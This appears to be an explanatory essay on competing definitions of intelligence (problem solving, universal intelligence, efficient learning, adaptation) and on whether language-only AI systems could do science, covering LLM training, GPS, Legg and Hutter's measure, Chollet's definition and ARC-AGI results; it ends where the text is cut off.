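# Is intelligence the ability to solve problems, and can a system that works only in language do science?

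## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Researchers disagree about how broad that is and how to measure it, and their dispute rests on an older one about what "intelligence" means. One common answer is that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, or reach goals, across many domains. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a mathematical measure in 2007. Other researchers define intelligence as efficient learning, and some thinkers define it as the ability to find problems and create explanations. The first question is which of these definitions is most useful.

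The other question is whether a system that learns from language, and works only in language, could solve scientific problems. It concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mostly from writing and work by producing text. Scientists also read and write a great deal, but they look through telescopes, run experiments and learn skills from colleagues in the lab as well.

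The term AGI is much younger than the field of AI. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which could reason with general knowledge and do almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious. The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", and emailing friends to ask for something less controversial. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel dates the book to 2005,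 while Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, date it to 2007. They also quote Goertzel's early description of such a system as having "the ability to solve general problems in a non-domain-restricted way". Problem solving was thus part of the term's meaning almost from the start. Goertzel concedes that no real system is totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined.

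Both questions arise whenever someone offers a scientific result as evidence of intelligence. Suppose a language model correctly proves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for fifty years. Someone who defines intelligence as problem solving can count the proof as evidence, and will then want to know how many other kinds of problem the system can solve. Someone who defines it as efficient learning first needs to know how much training and practice went into the proof. A critic who defines it as finding problems will point out that mathematicians supplied the conjecture.

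Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, takes the second of these positions. Of five common views of intelligence, Xu prefers the one that equates it with adapting to an environment, so a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, however hard the problems it solves. On this view, neither a calculator nor a program that finds answers by trying every possibility is intelligent. Xu even holds that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence while it is learning but not when it later applies what it has learned. If that is right, a model that had stopped learning could produce a proof using skill it had gained through intelligence, but producing the proof would not itself show intelligence.

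The definition of intelligence also affects which claims a scientific result could refute. Bergmann and Downie quote the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who claim that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". A series of discoveries by such a system would be strong evidence against this claim if human intelligence is the ability to solve problems, but the claim might still be true if human intelligence includes learning new tasks on the spot or finding one's way around a kitchen.

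### How a large language model works

Developers begin with a very large collection of text, which a program splits into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or another symbol, such as a comma, and each one has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Under most current schemes, a word is one to three tokens, as the philosopher Daniel Rothschild notes in *Language and Thought* (2024). Tokens can also be pieces of computer code, chemical formulas or formal proofs, which are written so that a program such as Lean can check every step.

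The model itself is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. Rothschild's example is the sentence that begins "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy". At first the network's probabilities are worthless. The training algorithm compares them with the token that really followed in the text, here "dog", and works out a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that token. If p was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. If p was 0.5, it is about 0.7, and a network that was certain of the right token would incur no penalty. The algorithm then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the total that training drives down is

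L = −[ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)],

where each term is the log-probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Developers repeat the procedure over trillions of tokens. This phase, which they call pretraining, accounts for the usual description of language models as next-word predictors.

To produce text, a program draws one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry to the extent that they improve prediction, without anyone writing them in. A fact about water helps to complete a sentence on its boiling point, and something like following the argument helps to predict the last line of a proof. Rothschild thinks this kind of training produces reasoning across many subjects, which few people expected in the mid-2010s, but in 2024 still listed careful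 work in logic and mathematics among the models' weak points.

Pretraining makes a model favour whatever people tend to write, including their mistakes. To get more correct answers, developers add reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. In mathematics, for example, the model might write a hundred attempts at a problem whose answer the developers know. A checking program gives 1 to each attempt that reaches the answer and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts, lowers it for those in the failures, and moves on to another problem. Lean can also do the checking, so a valid proof earns a reward even if no human has written anything like it. Where no automatic check exists, people can compare two answers and mark the better one. Models that have had a lot of this training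 tend to write out their working at length, as text, before they answer.

A model uses tools through ordinary software around it. The network cannot run a program or open a web page, but it can write a request in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as more tokens to continue from. The result might be a list of pages from a search tool or the output of a calculation from a code tool. A model can direct other running models in much the same way. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes that model, released in November 2026, coordinating hundreds of these "subagents", and sometimes more than a thousand.

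### Four meanings of "purely language-based"

People who ask whether a purely language-based system could do science may have any of these in mind:

- a system that learned from text alone, with no pictures, sound or sensor readings in its training data;
- a system that takes in and gives out nothing except text;
- a system with no tools or instruments, so that it can only write;
- a system whose developers trained it only to predict text, without rewards for getting things right.

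A system can have some of these properties without the others. Developers could train a model on millions of photographs but let users send it only typed questions. They could also train a model on text alone and reward it for correct proofs, which would make it purely language-based in its data but not in its training goal. GPT-3 had all four properties when OpenAI released it in 2020.

A text-only system has only text as its training data, input and output, with no images, instruments or body. It may or may not have learned from rewards. It is unclear whether a system that uses tools still counts as text-only, because some tools handle only symbols. Lean and a calculator work out consequences of what the model typed, and a search engine fetches what other people wrote. But a laboratory robot's results depend on what happens in the laboratory.

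None of today's leading models has all four properties. The best evidence about their training data is what the models can do. Anthropic reports that, on a test of reading charts without tools, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%. A model could hardly do this without having learned from images at some stage. It is harder to establish how many images the models learned from, and what those images showed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data among the things Anthropic did not disclose about the earlier Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and data that other models generated, but does not break the data down into text and pictures.

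Claude accepts images as input, but Anthropic states in the system card that it "outputs text only". When Fable 5.2 makes an animation, it writes code that another program turns into moving pictures.

A model may have tools for one task and not for another. In Anthropic's comparison, the three models operate a computer in one test (Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, the other two around 80%), but the chart test allowed them no tools. A user can also ask a number theory question of a model that has only its own text to work with. The training goal is the same whether or not the model has tools. Anthropic reports a phase of "post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, and discusses how the model behaved in its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which it earns rewards. OpenAI and Google also use reinforcement learning. A leading model of 2026 is therefore never a pure text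 predictor, even when it works without tools on a question entirely in words.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about text-only systems from recent results. A leading model may solve a problem entirely in language, with no pictures or tools, but its training included images. To infer that a text-only system could have done the same, we have to assume that the images made no difference. That assumption seems fairly safe for algebra, but it would need an argument for anatomy.

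### Three kinds of scientific problem

"Scientific problem" covers at least three sorts of work, and they make different demands on a system that has only language.

A mathematician who proves a theorem starts from axioms and earlier theorems and shows that a new statement follows from them. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The finished argument fits on paper, and a computer can check it once somebody has turned it into a formal proof. Converting it takes a long time and is a different task from discovering the proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours, which it could do because human mathematicians had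 already found one. Language models have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

Building a theory from recorded facts is less tidy. Johannes Kepler inherited Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars and could not make a circular orbit fit them closely enough. In 1609 he published a better answer, that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Brahe's observations were recorded as numbers, which anyone could type into a language model today. But the numbers did not follow from axioms, and they did not determine which curve to try. A program like Lean could not have certified the ellipse as correct. Astronomers had to judge it by how well it fitted the old positions and predicted new ones.

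Sometimes the facts are not recorded anywhere. In January 1610 Galileo Galilei pointed a telescope at Jupiter and saw small points of light beside it that changed position from night to night. These were moons, and no book of 1609 mentioned them, so someone had to look. By definition, a system without instruments cannot make such an observation, so the question about language has to be narrowed to whether the system could choose what to observe and make sense of the resulting report, while people or machines do the observing.

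Much research combines these kinds of work, and some is hard to classify. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics. Theoretical work on black holes often consists of deriving consequences from equations physicists already accept. When it does, the task is closer to Wiles's than to Kepler's, even though the subject is physics.

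## Intelligence as the ability to solve problems across many domains

Wiles wanted a proof and Kepler wanted an orbit, but neither knew at first how to find it. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, began to develop a theory of how people think in such situations. They describe a problem by its start state, its goal and the moves that turn one state into another. In one puzzle, for example, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries may never be outnumbered on either bank. A state records who is on which bank and where the boat is. A move takes one or two people across, and a solution is a series of permitted moves that gets everyone to the far side.

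This puzzle has so few states that a solver can try them all, but most problems have far too many. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's account of their theory as it stood in 1970, gives figures for the Logic Theorist, their early program for proving theorems in logic. To find its proofs by brute force, the program would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. For the more difficult proofs, it typically searched about 50 branches, because it used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which ones to follow. Simon and Newell thought this kind of selective search was also the central process in human problem solving, and Simon later extended the idea to scientific discovery.

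They also argued that watching people solve problems reveals a lot about the problems and rather little about the mental mechanisms people use to solve them. An adaptive system does what its task requires, so its own limits show only when the task is hard enough to reach them. This gives some support to defining intelligence by what a system can do, whatever it is made of.

### The General Problem Solver

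Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, wanted one program that could solve problems in many domains. They developed the first version of their General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) followed at the end of the next year. The program's method was means-ends analysis, which goes roughly like this:

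1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference between them.
2. Look in a "table of connections" for a move that tends to reduce that kind of difference.
3. If the move is possible, make it and start again. If it is not, set a subgoal of reaching a state in which it is possible, and use the same method on the subgoal.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, gives a small logic exercise as an example. The program has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". One difference is that R comes first in the starting statement and last in the goal. A rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" removes this difference, giving "if not P then Q, and R". The statement still has an "if … then" where the goal has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and swapping P and Q then produces the goal.

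The core of the program took up 4,700 words of computer memory and dealt only with abstract objects, operators and differences. Everything specific to a domain sat in a separate "task environment", which took another 2,100 words for logic and 900 for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. People had to write these task environments. They decided which differences mattered and which operators might reduce them, which is a large share of the work of solving a problem. The version that Newell describes had complete task environments for only these two domains, and GPS never solved real-world problems. The University of Texas at Austin's teaching page *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the aim fairly modestly, as a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area given knowledge about that area.

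So GPS used a general method but could do only a narrow range of things unaided. It also left out most of learning. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepts means-ends problem solving as a general description of human cognition, but adds a notion of strength to explain why people vary and why they improve with practice.

### Problem solving and general intelligence in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this pattern of positive correlations the g-factor, for "general intelligence". If intelligence consists of problem solving, people with high scores on intelligence tests should also be better at problems that look nothing like a test.

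Psychologists have tested how closely intelligence is related to problem solving using "microworlds", simulations in which a person manages a complicated system, such as a shop that must reach a revenue target within a set period. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues of studies that gave the same people intelligence tests and complex problem-solving tasks. The overall correlation was 0.43, so someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence (an IQ of 115 on the usual scale) would on average score 0.43 standard deviations above average on the tasks. The two measures share about 18% of their variance (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

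That link is substantial for psychology, but it does not come close to showing that intelligence and problem-solving ability are the same thing. Measurement error explains some of the gap, and subject knowledge, motivation and patience with simulations might explain more. The figure is about as consistent with intelligence helping people to solve problems as it is with intelligence being the ability to solve them.

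Chen has two other worries. One is that nobody has an exact definition of a "complex" problem, because what is complex for one solver may be trivial for another. The other is that a person inside a robot of superhuman strength and speed can solve many more problems than the same person outside it, but is surely no more intelligent.

A defender of the definition can reply that the robot's body is part of the environment, and that the agent is only whatever sends it instructions.

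Among people, skill in one domain is a sign of skill in others, but this pattern does not carry over to machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but could only play chess. A definition of intelligence that covers machines therefore has to include breadth explicitly.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Most involve an individual pursuing goals in partly unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

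Their strongest argument for the definition is its breadth. Reasoning, planning, abstraction and learning all help an agent reach its goals, so an agent that lacks one of them will do worse on some problems. Creativity also counts, as far as it affects performance. The definition covers these abilities without having to list them, and it can include others that humans lack.

To make the idea exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes strategy. The agent does not know the rules in advance, so learning is part of the task.

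Legg and Hutter then define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

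Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and agents that expect simple patterns likewise score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

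Suppose there were only three environments, with K = 2, 3 and 5. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| K | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.03125 × 0.6 ≈ 0.019 |
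| Total | 0.40625 | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist. An agent that was perfect in both of the more complex environments and useless in the simplest would score only 0.156. An agent's score depends on how much weight its successes carry, so succeeding in more environments does not always produce a higher score. Adding a second environment of complexity 5 would raise the generalist's score to 0.2625, above the specialist's. The full sum includes infinitely many environments, which gives a generalist many more places to earn reward.

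Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it fails at nearly everything except chess, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

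That suggestion is a little awkward for a definition that began with human intelligence. The weights make very simple games count for more than anything that resembles science. If the shortest program for an environment with a working laboratory were 1,000 bits long, the environment's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter could answer that any agent able to do science there would probably also do well in many simpler environments, and would get its high score from those.

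Applying the measure to a language model also requires deciding what counts as the agent. Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. It discusses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts without training and learns as it goes, so the report compares it with a language model's architecture and training algorithm together. A trained model has already learned from its training data, so a fair comparison would give AIXI the same data.

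Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, doubts that the framework suits every kind of intelligent behaviour. A program that generates pictures, for instance, has no obvious environment, goal or reward. One could treat a viewer's rating as the reward, but then the score depends on which viewer is chosen.

### Nobody can compute the score

No program can compute K for every environment. Finding a 500-bit program for an environment shows that K is at most 500. Showing that K is exactly 500 would require knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, and some of those may run forever with no sign that they will. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason.

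Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice they run some statistical tests, and a sequence that passes may still have a hidden pattern. Similarly, a tester could try the agent in a sample of environments and weight the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

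Another solution is to replace the infinite sum with a finite one. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, adds up an agent's weighted scores on a finite list of tasks. This sum can be computed, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

A third option is to replace K with a measure that a computer can calculate. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so programs that run for ever no longer prevent the calculation. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague used it in 1998 for the C-test, which asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Legg and Hutter admire the test but object that the test-taker only observes a sequence and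 never acts on anything.

The reply about definitions seems right. An incomputable quantity can still be a clear concept, and testers can estimate it. But an estimate is useful only if the quantity is well defined, and the next objection gives a reason to doubt that it is.

### The score depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A language could have a very short command for the third environment in the example above and only a long way to describe the first, which would swap their complexities. The specialist's score would then fall from 0.25 to about 0.031, while the generalist's would stay at 0.244. By this measure, the generalist would now be about eight times as intelligent as the specialist, although neither agent had changed its behaviour.

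These effects are limited because any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator. A few bits hardly matter for very complex objects, but they can matter a lot for the weights, because a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. Consider a version of AIXI built for one language, and an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent starts with the first action this AIXI would take, but the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. Some other language describes this environment so briefly that the environment gets 99% of the total weight. When scored in that second language, that version of AIXI gets at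 most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action gets at least 0.99.

The trick also works in reverse. An environment can behave normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, and give no reward ever again once it deviates. With enough weight on environments like this, any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

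Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another in every environment. If one agent beats a second in one environment, there is always some other environment where the first does worse because of what it does differently. So every ranking of agents depends on a decision about which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

The usual reply is that the languages in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the dependence in 2007, but expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. It is hard, however, to say which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's search for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily each can simulate the others. Müller found that none exists. They also consider accepting only languages with short translators to and from some standard language,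 but then somebody has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes more modestly that any class of machines suitable for induction must exclude those that allow arbitrary weights.

Other critics object to any weighting by simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not apply when environments are weighted by simplicity, because it assumes that they all have equal weight.

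It may be better to choose the weights openly. Genewein and colleagues say their use of the measure is "not literal", and suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also mention the softer option of giving those tasks more weight.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead uses a language model as the reference machine, so programs are descriptions in ordinary language. For an item that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a suitable program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Each description's score is the sum of two terms. The first is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the description after reading the sequence. This is the penalty from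 pretraining, measured in bits. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens that the model needs to carry out the description. Finding the lowest-scoring description is still impractical, so the method searches for good candidates and obtains an upper bound on the lowest score.

Hernández-Orallo gave the resulting test to twelve language models. More complex items were harder for them (a rank correlation of −0.79), even though the reference model had only 14 billion parameters. The models' abilities on the test also correlated at 0.76 with a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. So this kind of measure can work in practice. But the test's scale reflects what is easy to express in human language, and its items are still sequences to continue, so it covers much less than the original definition.

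### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block raised a different kind of objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table prepared in advance. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. But it only looks up entries, and most people would hesitate to call that intelligent. If they are right, no test of behaviour alone can establish intelligence, and neither can Legg and Hutter's measure.

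Such a table could never be built. If the judge typed only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, and a mathematical result about universal intelligence supports this. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first k actions in a table and doing anything afterwards. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so if k is large enough, the rewards after step k barely affect the score. If each step's reward counted 90% as much as the one before, a table covering 44 steps would come within 0.01 of the top score.

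Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it succeeds across a wide range of environments, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Ng also allows that systems that rely on memorisation can be intelligent, and treats the speed of learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet considers central to intelligence, as a separate matter.

Others would change the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a formula that scores a lookup table and an algorithm differently even when their outputs match. Legg and Hutter resist building efficiency into the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two for having a smaller brain. But this example is a stronger argument against rewarding small brains than against excluding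 lookup tables, since one can deny that the rat is more intelligent and still think a machine needs to do more than retrieve stored answers.

Block's example shows that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, but it does little to weaken the evidence from real machines. No feasible computer can store answers to every problem it might meet, so one that keeps solving new problems of many kinds must be doing something other than looking them up. In practice, however, the problems may not be new. Chen describes "benchmark leakage", in which a model has seen test questions, or very similar ones, in its training data, and then does better on the test than in real use. A lookup table small enough to build could produce a high score on old questions, but it could not produce the first proof of a theorem.

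## Intelligence as efficient learning of new tasks

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, but a simpler program of the same kind is easy to make. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that stores situations with good responses to them, and answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning the next one. Chollet concludes that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase that skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

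In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess well can probably learn many other things. But Deep Blue's programmers did most of the work that a human player does by learning. Chollet attributes the intelligence to such programmers and treats the program as their product, "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that record a proof.

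Training data can have the same effect as clever programmers. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found within days strategies that reliably beat it.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. To make this exact, he takes the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task, and asks where the information in that program could come from. The definition has four parts:

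- Scope is the set of tasks that count, with a value for each. Chollet would use tasks that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents.
- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution's information that the system has before it starts on the task. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the system still lacks, added up over every step of practice.
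- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines the system's initial knowledge with the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

For a system that reliably reaches the chosen level, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute this score exactly either.

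Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of the four. Suppose a system learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if the number is above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet infers that preparing for surprises takes extra information, which the shortest program for past data leaves out. The example is hand-picked, since the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false, but it shows why Chollet doesn't share Legg and Hutter's trust in Occam's razor.

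### Ten examples or ten thousand

Imagine two systems that start with the same relevant knowledge and both reach 90% accuracy on a new task, such as sorting an unfamiliar kind of X-ray. The fast learner needs 10 labelled examples to reach that accuracy, and the slow learner needs 10,000.

A definition based only on which problems a system can currently solve ranks the two learners equally. Legg and Hutter's measure can distinguish them only if practice is part of the environment in which the agent earns its reward. Suppose each learner earns nothing until it masters the task, and 90% of the available reward from then on. Over 20,000 rounds, the fast learner collects about 90% of the maximum and the slow learner 45%. Over ten million rounds, the gap shrinks to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

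The gap doesn't shrink under Chollet's formula. Suppose the task has a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.4, and both systems start with half the information in the solution (prior knowledge 0.5). The fast learner's ten examples supply the other half, so its experience is 0.5 and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.36. The slow learner absorbs very little from each example, so the formula counts much of the same information again at the next example. If each example contains on average 0.01 of the information in the solution, the slow learner's experience adds up to 100, and its score is 0.36 ÷ 100.5, or about 0.0036. The fast learner is about a hundred times as intelligent on this task.

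The ranking depends heavily on the assumption of equal prior knowledge. If the fast learner's developers had built in 99.8% of the solution, no more than 0.2% would be left as generalization difficulty, and its score would be at most about 0.0018, half the slow learner's. So we cannot tell which system is more intelligent from the number of examples alone. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, the relevant prior knowledge is very hard to estimate.

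### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and speed, and it faces new tasks that can arrive at any moment, under time pressure and on any subject. A doctor on a night shift in an emergency room works under roughly these conditions. Wang's definition is close to Xu's view that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent.

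Wang objects that the problem-solving definition needs to specify which problems require intelligence. If all problems do, a pocket calculator counts as intelligent. If only the problems that no computer can solve yet require it, every success of AI removes a problem from the list. Wang considers a fixed ability, however impressive, the opposite of intelligence. A system adapts when it adjusts sensibly in light of past experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

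Both X-ray learners adapt, so both have some intelligence in Wang's sense, though his definition gives no formula for comparing them. A deadline after 100 examples would show the difference. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or an expert intelligent. This correction seems sensible, because it would be odd to call a system highly intelligent if it adapted but kept failing at its tasks.

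LeCun made a similar point in 2026 by paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun meant that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without any prior training, and that current language models therefore lack it. Taken literally, requiring no prior training is too strict. Chollet points out that nothing can learn from data without some assumptions about it, and people get theirs from evolution and years of childhood. The remark is more useful as a reason to test systems on tasks they could not have prepared for.

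### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published such a test along with the definition. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second exactly, including its size.

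Each task has its own rule, so people and machines have only a few examples to learn it from. Some tasks are private, and developers never see them. To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet used only ideas that psychologists think infants have very early: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The tasks contain no words or pictures of real things.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, now calls this version ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. Scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

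Human scores depend a good deal on who takes the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that two people who checked the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts, which is a condition for including a task and not an average score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials in which about 500 members of the public could, between them, solve every game.

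AI scores started low on each version and then rose quickly. The recent figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, as of November 20, 2026.

| Version | People | Earlier AI score | Best AI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers); 64% (crowd-workers, public set) | Over 75% (OpenAI's o3-preview, December 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
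| ARC-AGI-3 | People solved every game | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The last row needs a qualification about memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so scores with the adapter seem the fairer comparison with human players. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without the adapter.

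### What the scores cost

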